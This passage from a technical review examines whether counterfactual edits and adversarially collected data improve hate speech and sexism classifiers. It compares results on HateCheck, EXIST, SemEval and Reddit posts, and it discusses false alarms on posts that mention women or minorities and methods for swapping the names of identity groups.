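M3 shows the largest rise on the tests from rounds 2 to 4, scoring 11 to 14 points higher than M2. Part of this rise comes from repetition, because the researchers copied the round 2 texts a hundred times, making them about three-fifths of M3's training data. Without copying, adding round 2 to the older data and round 1 raised the scores by about eight points on each of the three tests.

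### The rise from 60% to 95%

On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4, which scored 95% on hateful cases and 93% on harmless ones. M2 scored 91% on hateful cases but only 67% on harmless ones, which was worse than M1 did on harmless cases. This is probably because round 1 was 65% hateful and the researchers had copied it five times for training, which would push a classifier towards labelling text as hateful.

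Weighted by class size, M2's scores come to about 84% overall, so roughly 24 of the 35 points were gained before the project's training data contained any edits. Edits can have contributed only to the remaining 11 or so. Most of those came from the harmless cases, where accuracy rose by 26 points between M2 and M4. Counterfactual pairs should help with those cases, but so should the round 2 prompts and the even split between classes, and all three were introduced at the same time.

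Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck may not be an independent test. Their prompts for round 2 target many of the weaknesses HateCheck tests, and two of the four researchers had also worked on HateCheck. They found no exact matches between the two sets of texts and 21 after ignoring capitals and punctuation, too few to explain the gain. The larger concern is that annotators had practised the same categories, including quoted counter speech, harmless swearing and abuse of objects. Like Röttger and colleagues, they note that a good HateCheck score shows only that a classifier lacks certain weaknesses, not that it will do well on real posts.

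The gain did not appear on real posts. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) ran the four released classifiers on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a Singaporean dataset. Macro F1, averaged over the years, was 0.598, 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592 for the first through fourth classifiers. Across all the models they tested, a high rank on HateCheck did not go with a high rank on the Reddit posts. This is one source with its own labels, and the older datasets behind the first classifier may happen to fit those labels better. Still, film-review edits had helped BERT on this kind of out-of-domain test, whereas three rounds of new data brought no improvement here. The result matters in practice because people still use the last classifier widely. Its download page, *LFTW R4 Target* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), recorded about 1.2 million downloads in one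 month of 2026.

### Why two rounds can't isolate the edits

The last two rows of the macro F1 table seem to provide the missing comparison. One classifier was trained only on round 1, which has no edits, and the other only on round 2, which is half edits. Their training sets are similar in size, at about 8,900 and 8,000 texts. The classifier trained on round 2 scored 30 points higher on the round 3 test and 22 points higher on the round 4 test, but 11 points lower on the round 1 test.

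But the rounds differ in much more than the edits. Round 2 has equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, and its annotators had more experience, a list of prompts and a stronger classifier to write against. Round 2 also has an advantage in testing, because the test rounds, 3 and 4, are also half edits and evenly split between hateful and harmless texts. A classifier that has learned how this team edits will do better on them, as happened with the film reviews.

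A fair comparison would draw both classifiers' training data from the same rounds. Rounds 2 to 4 contain about 12,000 original training texts, so one classifier could be trained on all of them and another on 6,000 of them plus their 6,000 edits. Both could then be tested on posts from another source. Vidgen and colleagues did not run this comparison, and proposed only a related one as future work, training on originals and testing on edits or the reverse. Anyone can run the fair comparison, because their *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) marks every text as an original or an edit and links the two. Sen and colleagues used these links to train BERT with and without edits on training sets of equal size, and found that including edits gained three points out-of-domain and lost five in-domain.

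Writing to fool a classifier may help or harm regardless of any edits, so it needs its own control. The best evidence comes from question answering. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either with a model to fool or without one. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions, but worse across 12 datasets from other sources. The hate speech results show the same pattern, with large gains on texts written to be difficult and none on the Reddit posts. For natural language inference, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) found that adversarial data overtook ordinary data after many rounds, so three or four rounds may be too few to judge the method.

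### Three more rounds with emoji

In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) extended the same procedure to hate expressed partly in emoji. They started with a classifier trained on all four earlier rounds. It did well on plain text, but annotators fooled it with more than 60% of their new texts. Over three weeks, ten annotators produced 5,912 texts, pairing each original with an edit that had the opposite label. They changed either the emoji or a few words, so that neither an emoji nor a group's name alone would determine the label.

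One round of about 2,000 texts produced nearly all of the improvement. Kirk and colleagues do not report macro F1, but F1 on the new emoji tests rose from 0.49 to 0.77 and then stayed level, while F1 on the older plain-text tests fell from 0.85 to 0.84. On HatemojiCheck, a set of 3,930 cases modelled on HateCheck, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% after the first round and was 87% after the third. The study did not train a classifier without the edits, so it shows that the procedure as a whole works quickly on a narrow gap in the training data, but not how much the edits contributed. The first classifier had seen very few emoji in training, and 2,000 ordinary texts with emoji might have closed much of the same gap.

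### A German comparison at equal size

The closest later attempt to separate the parts of the procedure used German texts. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) gave annotators a different task in each of four rounds. In the first, annotators wrote freely to fool the classifier. In the second, they checked machine translations of the English texts from Vidgen and colleagues. In the third, they checked newspaper sentences that the classifier had flagged, nearly all of which were harmless. In the fourth, they edited earlier texts to change the label, using texts that the classifier had misclassified or classified with low confidence.

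The researchers then added 800 texts from one round at a time to the same existing training data, and tested the results on the German HateCheck. These are accuracies in per cent, with translations left out:

| HateCheck cases | Nothing added | Freely written | News sentences | Mostly edits | All rounds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements that name a group (harmless) | 35.7 | 82.1 | 80.7 | 93.6 | 90.7 |
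| Denials of hate (harmless) | 24.3 | 55.0 | 62.9 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Direct threats (hateful) | 93.6 | 85.7 | 66.5 | 55.7 | 86.5 |
| Implicit hate (hateful) | 74.5 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 77.9 |
| All cases | 76.8 | 79.6 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 86.6 |

The edits did the most to prevent false alarms. They raised accuracy on all nine harmless tests but lowered it on 17 of the 18 hateful ones, and across all cases they did slightly worse than the same number of freely written texts. Errors shifted in the same direction between M2 and M3. News sentences that merely mention a group had a similar effect, so the shift doesn't require edits. This supports Wiegand and colleagues' simpler remedy of adding ordinary posts that contain the misleading words.

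The comparison still doesn't cleanly test counterfactual pairs. About 39% of the texts in the editing round were hateful, compared with 46% in the freely written round, which explains some of the shift towards "harmless". More importantly, most of the originals of the edited texts belonged to earlier rounds, so the 800 texts mostly contained only one half of each pair, and the method needs both halves to break a spurious link. The mixed sample did best by a wide margin, but only about 100 of its 800 texts would have come from the editing round, so its lead is stronger evidence for the value of variety than for the value of edits.

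## Sentiment, sexism and hate speech compared under one design

Studies of film reviews, sexist tweets and hate speech used different classifiers, measures and baselines, so the sizes of their gains are hard to compare. Sen and colleagues removed most of these differences by training the same classifiers in the same way on all three datasets. With BERT, edits lowered the in-domain score and raised the out-of-domain score in every task, and the out-of-domain gain was by far the largest for sexism.

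### Training sets of equal size

Sen and colleagues reused existing edits of film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues, sexist tweets from Samory and colleagues, and hate speech from Vidgen and colleagues. For each task, they trained one classifier on originals alone and another on a same-sized set in which edits replaced some of the originals.

Edits made up half of the augmented set for sentiment and hate speech. For sexism they made up a quarter, as in Samory and colleagues' experiments, because only the non-sexist class had edits. The hate speech collection is also much larger than the sexism one. Sen and colleagues' 2022 follow-up, which has the same set-up, lists 12,291 original training texts and 10,948 edits for hate speech, compared with 2,854 originals and 912 edits for sexism.

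They trained logistic regression and BERT classifiers five times each. They then tested each classifier on original texts from the same source as its training data and on one dataset from another source, with no edited texts in either test set.

### Test sets from two competitions

The out-of-domain test for sentiment was a set of tweets from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The tests for sexism and hate speech came from academic competitions, in which organisers publish labelled texts and teams submit classifiers.

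The sexism test came from EXIST, a competition on English and Spanish posts (Rodríguez-Sánchez, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of EXIST 2021*). The organisers searched Twitter for phrases that people often use to belittle women, and added common expressions that are less often sexist. Five crowdworkers labelled each tweet, and two experts reviewed the doubtful cases, changing about 10% of the English labels. Sen and colleagues used the English training portion, which has 1,636 sexist tweets and 1,800 others.

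EXIST defines sexism more broadly than the codebook behind the training tweets. Of its five categories, the two closest to the codebook (stereotypes about women's roles, and attacks on feminism or denials of inequality) cover only 46% of the sexist tweets. The rest fall under objectification, sexual harassment and hatred of women. EXIST also counts reports of sexist behaviour as sexist, so a woman's tweet about a sexist remark made to her can be labelled sexist. This rule favours a classifier that reacts strongly to gender words, because some tweets it flags for the wrong reason still count as correct.

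For hate speech, Sen and colleagues used 3,000 English tweets that Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) published in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, half about women and half about immigrants. Crowdworkers and two experts labelled them, and 1,260 (42%) are hateful. That share is artificially high because only about 10% of the tweets originally annotated were hateful, and the organisers selected extra hateful ones for the competition. A classifier that flags texts more readily can score a higher macro F1 on such a test but a lower one on an ordinary stream of posts.

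Here too, the definitions of hate differ between the training and test data. Vidgen and colleagues labelled a training text hateful if it abused people for a group characteristic. In the test, 81% of the hateful tweets about women attack an individual woman, and some of these might count only as personal insults under the training definition. The test also covers two groups, while the training texts cover many.

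### BERT's results

These are BERT's macro F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | In-domain, without edits | In-domain, with edits | Out-of-domain, without edits | Out-of-domain, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In-domain F1 falls by a similar amount on all three tasks, three to five points (hundredths of F1). Out-of-domain F1 rises by two points for sentiment, three for hate speech and ten for sexism. Kaushik and colleagues had found the same pattern for sentiment with BERT, with a small loss on reviews and a small gain on tweets.

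The sexism result also weakens the idea that the method failed on inference because the texts were short. It is consistent with the alternative that edits to short texts can work when the construct depends on a few kinds of words.

BERT's score fell by 28 points between the in-domain and out-of-domain sexism tests when it was trained without edits, and by 15 when it was trained with them. For sentiment, the edits eliminated a six-point drop. For hate speech, they only reduced the drop from 35 points to 27, even though they replaced half of the training texts. The mismatch in definitions is probably one reason the drop stayed so large.

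The in-domain score of 0.98 for hate speech is surprisingly high, given that annotators wrote these texts to fool a classifier. Vidgen and colleagues' classifiers scored below 0.80 on the tests from rounds 2 to 4, but half of those test texts were edits, whereas Sen and colleagues tested only on originals. The score is probably so high because the originals contain strong regularities, which a classifier can use as long as no edits are present to balance them. If so, much of the five-point drop comes from losing a shortcut that did not help on other data.

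This baseline is also unusual because annotators had deliberately put misleading words into the adversarial originals. The edits may partly have repaired a problem that the collection method created, so we can't infer from the three-point gain how much editing ordinary posts would help.

### How good the out-of-domain scores are

As a rough benchmark, the best English entry in the EXIST competition reached 0.77 macro F1 after training on the competition's own data, although it was scored on a different portion of that data. BERT trained on Samory and colleagues' tweets scored 0.56, and replacing a quarter of its training set with edits raised its score about halfway to 0.77.

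According to the counts in Sen and colleagues' follow-up, 72% of the sexist EXIST tweets and 58% of the non-sexist ones contain a gendered word. A rule that labeled every tweet with a gendered word as sexist would score about 0.56, the same as BERT trained without counterfactual edits.

Most of the edits removed gender words, so they could have raised BERT's score merely by making it more sensitive to the topic of gender. The follow-up includes results for only the EXIST tweets that contain a gendered word, where the presence of such a word can't separate sexist tweets from non-sexist ones. On these tweets, BERT still scored 0.65 with the edits and 0.57 without them. Most of the gain therefore remains, although some of it reflects a greater tendency to label any tweet about women sexist.

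The hate speech competition was harder for its entrants. The 69 English submissions scored 0.448 on average, and the best scored 0.651. Labelling every tweet harmless would have scored 0.367. BERT trained on Vidgen and colleagues' texts, without the competition's training data, would have come first with edits and second without them. On this test, the choice of training collection apparently mattered more than the choice between originals and edits.

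Basile and colleagues also examined 569 tweets that the top three systems all mislabelled. Of these, 507 (89%) were harmless tweets that the systems had flagged. One was an affectionate message about the writer's mother that used an insult as a joke.

Each of these comparisons uses only one out-of-domain dataset, so the tasks could rank differently on another. For example, Di Bonaventura and colleagues' test on Reddit posts gave a less favourable result for hate speech. *People Make Better Edits* later tested sexism and hate speech classifiers on several out-of-domain datasets each.

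### Logistic regression and the role of pretraining

With logistic regression, sentiment classification improved the most. Its out-of-domain score rose 16 points, from 0.58 to 0.74, compared with a two-point gain for BERT.

Pretraining is a plausible explanation. Logistic regression learns only from the training texts, so without edits nothing corrects a misleading weight such as the one on "horror". BERT has already learned from pretraining which words usually express approval or disapproval. Even without edits, it scored 0.83 on the tweets, nine points higher than logistic regression with edits, which left less room for the edits to improve it.

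Knowing English helps BERT less with sexism, because whether a polite remark about women's abilities counts as sexist depends on the codebook's definition, which BERT has to learn from the training examples. The edits show what that definition includes and excludes. Joshi and He's inference results are consistent with this, since edits helped BERT more than RoBERTa, which has more pretraining.

The ranking is less clear for logistic regression in the follow-up. On the half of the SemEval tweets that contain an identity term, its hate speech score rose from 0.40 to 0.58, slightly more than the gain for sentiment. But it would have scored 0.37 on these tweets by calling every one harmless, so the classifier trained on the adversarial originals had learned almost nothing useful for them and had a lot of room to improve. On the EXIST tweets with gendered words, its sexism score rose only from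 0.51 to 0.56.

### A later comparison with a stronger model

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) also compared several tasks in *SALAD*, using RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of RoBERTa. They mainly wanted to test their own training method, but they included human edits as a baseline for sentiment, sexism and inference. They added the edits to the originals, so the classifier with edits had more training data than the one without.

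Another of their baselines helps to separate the effect of the edits from the effect of extra data. It adds a copy of each text in which a program has replaced a word with a synonym, or inserted, deleted or swapped words at random. The copies keep the original label. They therefore enlarge the training set without teaching the classifier what would change the label. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs:

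| Test data | Originals only | Random changes added | Human edits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (in-domain) | 94.1 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Kaggle tweets, sentiment (out-of-domain) | 73.0 | 81.2 | 80.7 |
| Four sentiment datasets, average (out-of-domain) | 85.6 | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| Sexist and other tweets (in-domain) | 92.7 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| Workplace statements, sexism (out-of-domain) | 81.0 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
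| MNLI-hard, inference (out-of-domain) | 73.6 | 71.0 | 71.6 |

Human edits raised accuracy on the Kaggle tweets by nearly eight points over training on originals only, but random changes raised it by slightly more. Taken alone, the gain from human edits looks like a problem for the pretraining explanation, because RoBERTa-large has more pretraining than BERT and should have gained less. On sentiment, these results show no benefit from flipping the label, since a program that shuffled a few words did as well as the human edits or better, at almost no cost.

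The order is different for sexism, where human edits gained two points and random changes gained less than one, so the edits may have contributed something that extra data did not. The advantage is only 1.5 points over three runs, much less than the ten points Sen and colleagues found on EXIST, but in both cases the edits did better than a baseline without them. The difference between the two results could come from the test data, the larger model or the way the training sets were built.

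On the inference test, a harder part of MNLI, accuracy fell by two points with human edits. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that edits have no advantage over ordinary pairs, but the result is worse than theirs because even the additional data did not help.

Results still depended on the task when language models wrote the edits. Wang and colleagues tested classifiers in six languages on counterfactual texts that people had annotated. Training with machine edits generally improved topic classification in every language. It lowered inference results in English, while training on several languages together improved them in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

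### Automatically altered texts

Sen and colleagues also tested their classifiers on adversarial examples that a program generated by altering texts to cause errors. Training with counterfactual edits did not improve the classifiers' performance on these examples.

Counterfactual pairs teach a classifier which changes to a text should change its label. They include few examples of changes that should leave the label the same, such as swapping in an unusual synonym. Many automatic attacks rely on such changes, so robustness to them would need separate training.

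### How many edits a training set needs

Replacing half the training set is expensive when every edit costs money. In their follow-up, Sen and colleagues replaced only 20% when they trained BERT on one type of edit at a time, because there were too few edits of some types to fill half. These classifiers still scored higher on macro F1 than those trained without edits, both on the tweets that mention a group and on HateCheck.

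A fifth can therefore be enough for a gain, although the result doesn't identify the best share. There is probably a limit, as Joshi and He found for inference.

### Construct-driven and construct-agnostic edits

Sen and colleagues then divided the edits into two types to find out which produced the gains. Construct-driven edits change the words that express the construct; most of the sexism edits did this by replacing gender words. Construct-agnostic edits, such as adding "not" to "Muslims are a threat to the UK", change a more general property of the text that can alter the label in many tasks.

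Whether an edit is construct-driven depends on the task. Changing "hate" to "love" is construct-driven in sentiment analysis, where emotional words express the construct. In hate speech detection, Sen and colleagues use the label only for edits to identity terms. The distinction matters because the sexism edits mainly change gender words, while 55% of the hate speech edits change an emotional word.

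A program assigned the types by finding the words that differed between an original and its edit and looking them up in lexicons (lists of gender words, negations and so on). Sen and colleagues checked 100 pairs by hand and found that the program had assigned 89 correctly. Because some pairs were in the wrong group, the measured differences between the types are probably a little smaller than the real ones.

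Construct-driven edits worked best for sexism, and a mixture of both types worked best for hate speech. The hate speech result matches what Joshi and He's argument about incomplete edits would predict. The sexism result does not, most likely because sexism depends on gender words.

The test sets may also have contributed to the difference. Gendered words are more common in the sexist EXIST tweets than in the non-sexist ones, so a classifier benefits from giving them more weight. In the SemEval test, identity terms appear in 50% of the hateful tweets and 50% of the harmless ones, according to the counts in the follow-up. Their presence alone therefore doesn't help predict the label, and edits that make a classifier focus on them are less useful. This even split arose partly because Basile and colleagues searched for tweets containing neutral words for the two groups as well as derogatory ones.

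Neither type of edit was clearly better when Sen and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the tweets that contain a gendered word or identity term. The advantage of construct-driven edits is therefore uncertain for a sexism classifier that judges posts about women. Construct-driven edits are often the easiest to write, which may explain why crowdworkers produced so many of them, but ease is a poor reason to prefer them.

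### What the word weights can show

To explain the gains, Sen and colleagues examined which words had the greatest weight in logistic regression models trained with and without edits. They used word lists to separate core features from the rest, and concluded that edits make a classifier rely less on spurious features and more on core ones. For example, the weight of "football" fell in the sexism data.

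In the hate speech data without edits, the word with the greatest weight towards "hateful" was "love". Annotators had often expressed contempt in positive words to fool the classifier, and edits that turned an attack into a friendly statement could break the link between such words and the hateful label. BERT seems to have had a similar problem. When trained without edits, it misclassified friendly HateCheck sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which BERT trained with edits labelled correctly.

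This analysis explains logistic regression better than it explains BERT, which can take the rest of the sentence into account. Ranking the three tasks by how much the edits helped also gives a different order for each classifier, so the two may have improved for different reasons.

A larger difficulty is that Sen and colleagues counted gender words as core features of sexism and identity terms as core features of hate speech, so any increase in the weight of "women" or "Muslims" counts as an improvement. But a group's name doesn't make a sentence hateful. A classifier that gives these words more weight will detect more attacks on a group, but it will also flag more harmless posts that mention the group, unless it takes account of the rest of the sentence.

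## False alarms on posts that mention women or minorities

In their 2022 follow-up, Sen and colleagues tested whether training on counterfactual edits leads classifiers to flag more harmless posts that mention women or minorities. On real posts, BERT trained with the edits missed less abuse but raised more false alarms. Its false positive rate for sexism rose from 0.16 to 0.37.

### How a group's name comes to predict abuse

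Classifiers raised false alarms on comments that mention minorities before anyone trained them on counterfactual edits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to show that imbalances in training data can cause what they called unintended bias. For example, the word "gay" was relatively common in comments labelled toxic, so a classifier learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity and often flagged harmless comments that contained it.

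Counterfactual edits can correct such an imbalance if the editor keeps the group's name and changes what the text says about the group. The name then appears under both labels, as "horror" did in the film reviews. If the editor deletes the name instead, the imbalance gets worse.

Suppose a training set contains 100 sexist tweets, all of which mention women, and 100 harmless tweets, 30 of which do. Of the 130 tweets that mention women, 77% are sexist. Edited versions of the sexist tweets then replace half of the harmless ones, as in the sexism experiments, and every edit changes "women" to "people". Only 15 harmless tweets that mention women remain, so 87% of the tweets that mention women are now sexist. The edits also keep the hostile wording of the originals but are labeled harmless, which makes that wording less useful for detecting sexism. Both changes push the classifier to rely on the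 word "women", so it becomes more likely to flag a tweet about a women's football match.

The hate speech edits should do less of this, because many of them keep the group's name and they go in both directions. Consistent with this, BERT's false positive rate on real posts rose by 7 points for hate speech, compared with 21 points for sexism.

### Who bears the cost

People who mention a group without attacking it often belong to it. Sen and colleagues were especially concerned about people who report or protest against abuse, since a post about a sexist remark usually contains gender words and may quote the remark. A platform that removes such posts punishes people for objecting to behaviour its rules forbid.

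Survey evidence suggests that wrongful removals affect some groups more than others. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, analysed survey answers from 909 social media users in 2021. Conservative, transgender and Black participants reported more removals than others. Black participants often lost posts about racism or racial justice, and transgender participants often lost posts about being transgender or queer. Many of these posts followed the site's rules or fell into a grey area. Conservative participants' removed posts more often contained misinformation or offensive content. The survey relied on participants' own accounts and doesn't show how many of the removals began with a classifier.

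*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services directly, sending them more than five million queries in 2024. On one dataset, Google's general language service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless. The researchers also read a sample of 928 false alarms from all five services. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% were neutral statements flagged only because they named the group, and another 6% to 9% were counter speech.

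### False alarms and misses on two tests

Sen and colleagues trained the classifiers on the same data as in their comparison of the three tasks. They first tested them on the out-of-domain tweets that contain a relevant word from published word lists: 2,224 EXIST tweets with a gendered word and 1,490 SemEval tweets with an identity term. They also tested the hate speech classifiers on all of the HateCheck cases and the sexism classifiers on the 509 about women.

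These are the results for BERT. Sen and colleagues published the F1 scores and error rates, and the last column follows from the error rates by simple arithmetic:

| Test | Training | Macro F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate | True positive rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | Without edits | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Sexism, real posts | With edits | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
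| Hate speech, real posts | Without edits | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Hate speech, real posts | With edits | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | Without edits | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | With edits | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Hate speech, all of HateCheck | Without edits | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Hate speech, all of HateCheck | With edits | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

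Macro F1 rose and misses fell in all four comparisons, but false positives rose in three. With edits, logistic regression had higher F1, fewer misses and more false positives on every test, including hate speech on HateCheck, where its false positive rate rose from 0.45 to 0.50.

The figures for sexism on real posts probably understate the harm to people who report abuse, because EXIST labels their reports as sexist, so flagging them never counts as a false positive.

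### More flagging or better discrimination

Any classifier can miss fewer harmful texts by flagging more texts of every kind. One way to check for this is to subtract the false positive rate from the true positive rate (the share of harmful texts the classifier catches). A classifier that flags texts at random scores 0 however often it flags them, and a perfect one scores 1.

On the sexism posts, BERT trained without edits flagged 36% of the sexist tweets and 16% of the harmless ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. With edits, it flagged 67% and 37%, a gap of 30 points. The classifier therefore got better at telling the two kinds of tweet apart, though it also flagged far more of both.

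On the HateCheck cases about women, BERT trained without edits flagged 43% of the sexist cases and 32% of the others, a difference of 11 points. Trained with edits, it flagged 59% and 49%, a difference of 10 points. It caught more sexist cases only because it flagged more cases of every kind, yet its macro F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.53. Macro F1 can rise this way because 73% of these cases are sexist. The rates imply that BERT flagged about 40% of all the cases without edits and 56% with them. A classifier that flagged cases at random would gain the same four points of F1 by raising its flagging rate that much.

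This measure depends on the threshold, the score above which a classifier flags a text. Lowering the threshold of the classifier trained without edits might have produced part of the rise from 0.20 to 0.30. A fairer comparison would test which classifier catches more abuse when both have the same false positive rate, but Sen and colleagues report results at only one threshold for each.

More than half of the EXIST tweets in this test are sexist, but most posts that mention women are not, so false alarms would make up a larger share of flagged posts in practice. Suppose a site receives 1,000 posts that mention women, of which 100 are sexist. At the published rates, BERT trained without edits would catch 36 of the sexist posts and flag 144 harmless ones. Trained with edits, it would catch 67 and flag 333. Each additional sexist post caught would bring about six more false alarms. For hate speech,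 the same calculation gives about three.

Whether these false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged post. If a moderator reads it first, a false alarm mainly wastes the moderator's time, but if the site removes it automatically, the writer loses a post that should have stayed up.

### Why hate speech on HateCheck was the exception

Counterfactual augmentation cut BERT's false positive rate for hate speech on HateCheck from 0.24 to 0.08, and BERT also missed less hate speech. Sen and colleagues attribute this to the many hate speech edits that changed an emotional word, giving BERT pairs of posts that named the same group but expressed opposite sentiments.

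HateCheck's composition supports this. It has 189 harmless cases that say something positive about a group, and the 16-point fall corresponds to about 186 cases, so better performance on this one kind of statement could account for much of the improvement. Another 322 harmless cases, such as swearing at nobody in particular or abuse of objects, are not about a protected group, so the overall false positive rate on HateCheck only partly measures bias against groups.

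HateCheck also closely resembles the edits. Röttger and colleagues built many of its harmless cases by reversing the sentiment, negating the attack or quoting it, as the annotators who worked for Vidgen and colleagues often did. BERT's training data contained these kinds of changes only when it included the edits. The real tweets offer no such advantage to the model trained with edits, and on them training with the edits raised false positives for hate speech as well.

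The exception did not apply to logistic regression, probably because that model does not use context, so a higher weight for a group's name counts against a friendly sentence as much as a hostile one.

### Which edits raise false alarms

If deleted names cause the problem, construct-driven edits should produce more false positives than construct-agnostic ones, which usually leave the name in place. Sen and colleagues trained separate classifiers on each type and on an equal mixture. On HateCheck, BERT trained on construct-driven edits had the highest false positive rate for both hate speech and sexism. On the real posts, it again had the highest rate for hate speech, but the ranking of the classifiers for sexism was unclear.

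They give exact figures by type only for in-domain texts. These are BERT's results on 886 texts that contain a gendered word, 385 of them harmless:

| Training data for sexism | Share of edits | Macro F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0% | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Equal mixture of types | 20% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Construct-agnostic edits | 20% | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
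| Construct-driven edits | 20% | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Edits sampled regardless of type | 25% | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The types rank in the expected order, but the differences between them are small. The mixture and construct-driven edits differ by four points, or about 15 texts. The jump to 0.41 in the last row is much larger, although that training set had only slightly more edits. The amount of editing may therefore matter at least as much as the type, but the classifiers' training settings also differed, so the table isn't enough to establish this. For hate speech, the corresponding test had only about 40 harmless texts, too few to rank the types.

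Sen and colleagues recommend mixing edit types. For hate speech, the mixture produced fewer false positives than construct-driven edits without lowering F1. The reasoning is sound because a mixture includes harmless texts that still name the group. But in the sexism table, the mixture produced more false positives than using no edits. All of the sexism edits went into the harmless class, so no mixture of them could include a harmless tweet about women turned into a sexist one.

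### Swapping one group's name for another

Another approach uses a program to replace one group's name with another's and keep the label, rather than changing the text until its label changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, start from a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They also use the term counterfactual augmentation for adding such texts to the training data, although these texts teach the classifier to ignore a change rather than respond to it.

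To measure the problem, they average the absolute difference |f(x) − f(x′)|, where f is the predicted probability of toxicity, x is a text and x′ is the same text with a different group's name. A gap of 0 means that swapping names never changes the prediction. They trained neural networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and compared three remedies:

- **Blindness** replaces every group's name with the same marker, so the classifier can't tell which group a text mentions.
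- **Augmentation** adds copies of the training texts with other groups' names and the original label.
- **Logit pairing** adds a penalty, λ·|g(x) − g(x′)|, to the quantity that training minimises. Here g is the classifier's score before its conversion to a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Method | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Average gap, real harmless comments | Average gap, harmless template sentences |
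|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.127 | 0.226 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Adding swapped texts barely reduced the gap on real comments and widened it on the template sentences. This is probably because ordinary training penalises each wrong prediction separately, so it does not push the predictions for two versions of a text to agree. Logit pairing, which penalises differences between the two predictions, almost eliminated the gap.

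Equal treatment doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. Blindness closed the gap completely by giving both harmless sentences a score of 0.61, so the classifier would flag both at the usual threshold of 0.5. It had learned to treat any mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, much as Sen and colleagues' sexism classifiers learned from the edits to treat mentions of gender as a sign of sexism.

The remedies that narrowed the gap made the classifier better at recognising harmless comments that name a group, but worse at catching toxic ones. Garg and colleagues found 83 toxic comments that the classifier caught after ordinary training but missed after training with strong logit pairing, and only 20 for which the reverse was true. For 27 of the 83, one of the researchers judged that naming a different group would have changed the correct label. They call such swaps asymmetric counterfactuals.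 For example, "That's so gay" uses the word as an insult, but "That's so straight" doesn't.

Asymmetry can also come from the definition of hate. Vidgen and colleagues excluded men, white people and heterosexuals from the groups their definition protects. Under their rules, replacing "women" with "men" in a hateful text would make it non-hateful, so a program that made the swap but kept the label would add an error to the training data. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid such errors by applying logit pairing only to harmless comments. Logit pairing still removed most of the gap on toxic comments, because the classifier had learned to treat all the names as near-synonyms.

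The method also depends on a complete list of names. On 12 names that Garg and colleagues left out of training, even the strongest logit pairing reduced the gap only from 0.091 to 0.076.

### Machine-written swaps in Dutch

Language models could write more natural swaps than a program that replaces one word. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, tested this with BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT. They had a language model rewrite 2,649 posts that contained a word from their list of 85 Dutch terms for social groups. The model either chose the new group itself or took it from the list. For comparison, one program replaced terms using a dictionary, and another kept only the swaps that a language model rated at least as likely as the original sentence.

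The test consisted of short templates such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by a group's name, half of them toxic. The gap here measures how much the predicted label changed when the name did:

| Swaps used in training | Toxic templates | Harmless templates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Language model, free choice of group | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Language model, group from the list | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
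| Program, likely sentences only | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Program, dictionary | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Bauer and colleagues conclude that swaps written by a language model did not improve fairness, particularly for toxic texts. Their results support this only for the toxic templates, where all four methods widened the gap. On harmless templates, the language model's swaps almost eliminated the gap, and on average they narrowed it by a third or more. They also reduced the largest difference in error rates between groups from 0.53 to 0.18 and 0.25, compared with 0.36 for the dictionary method.

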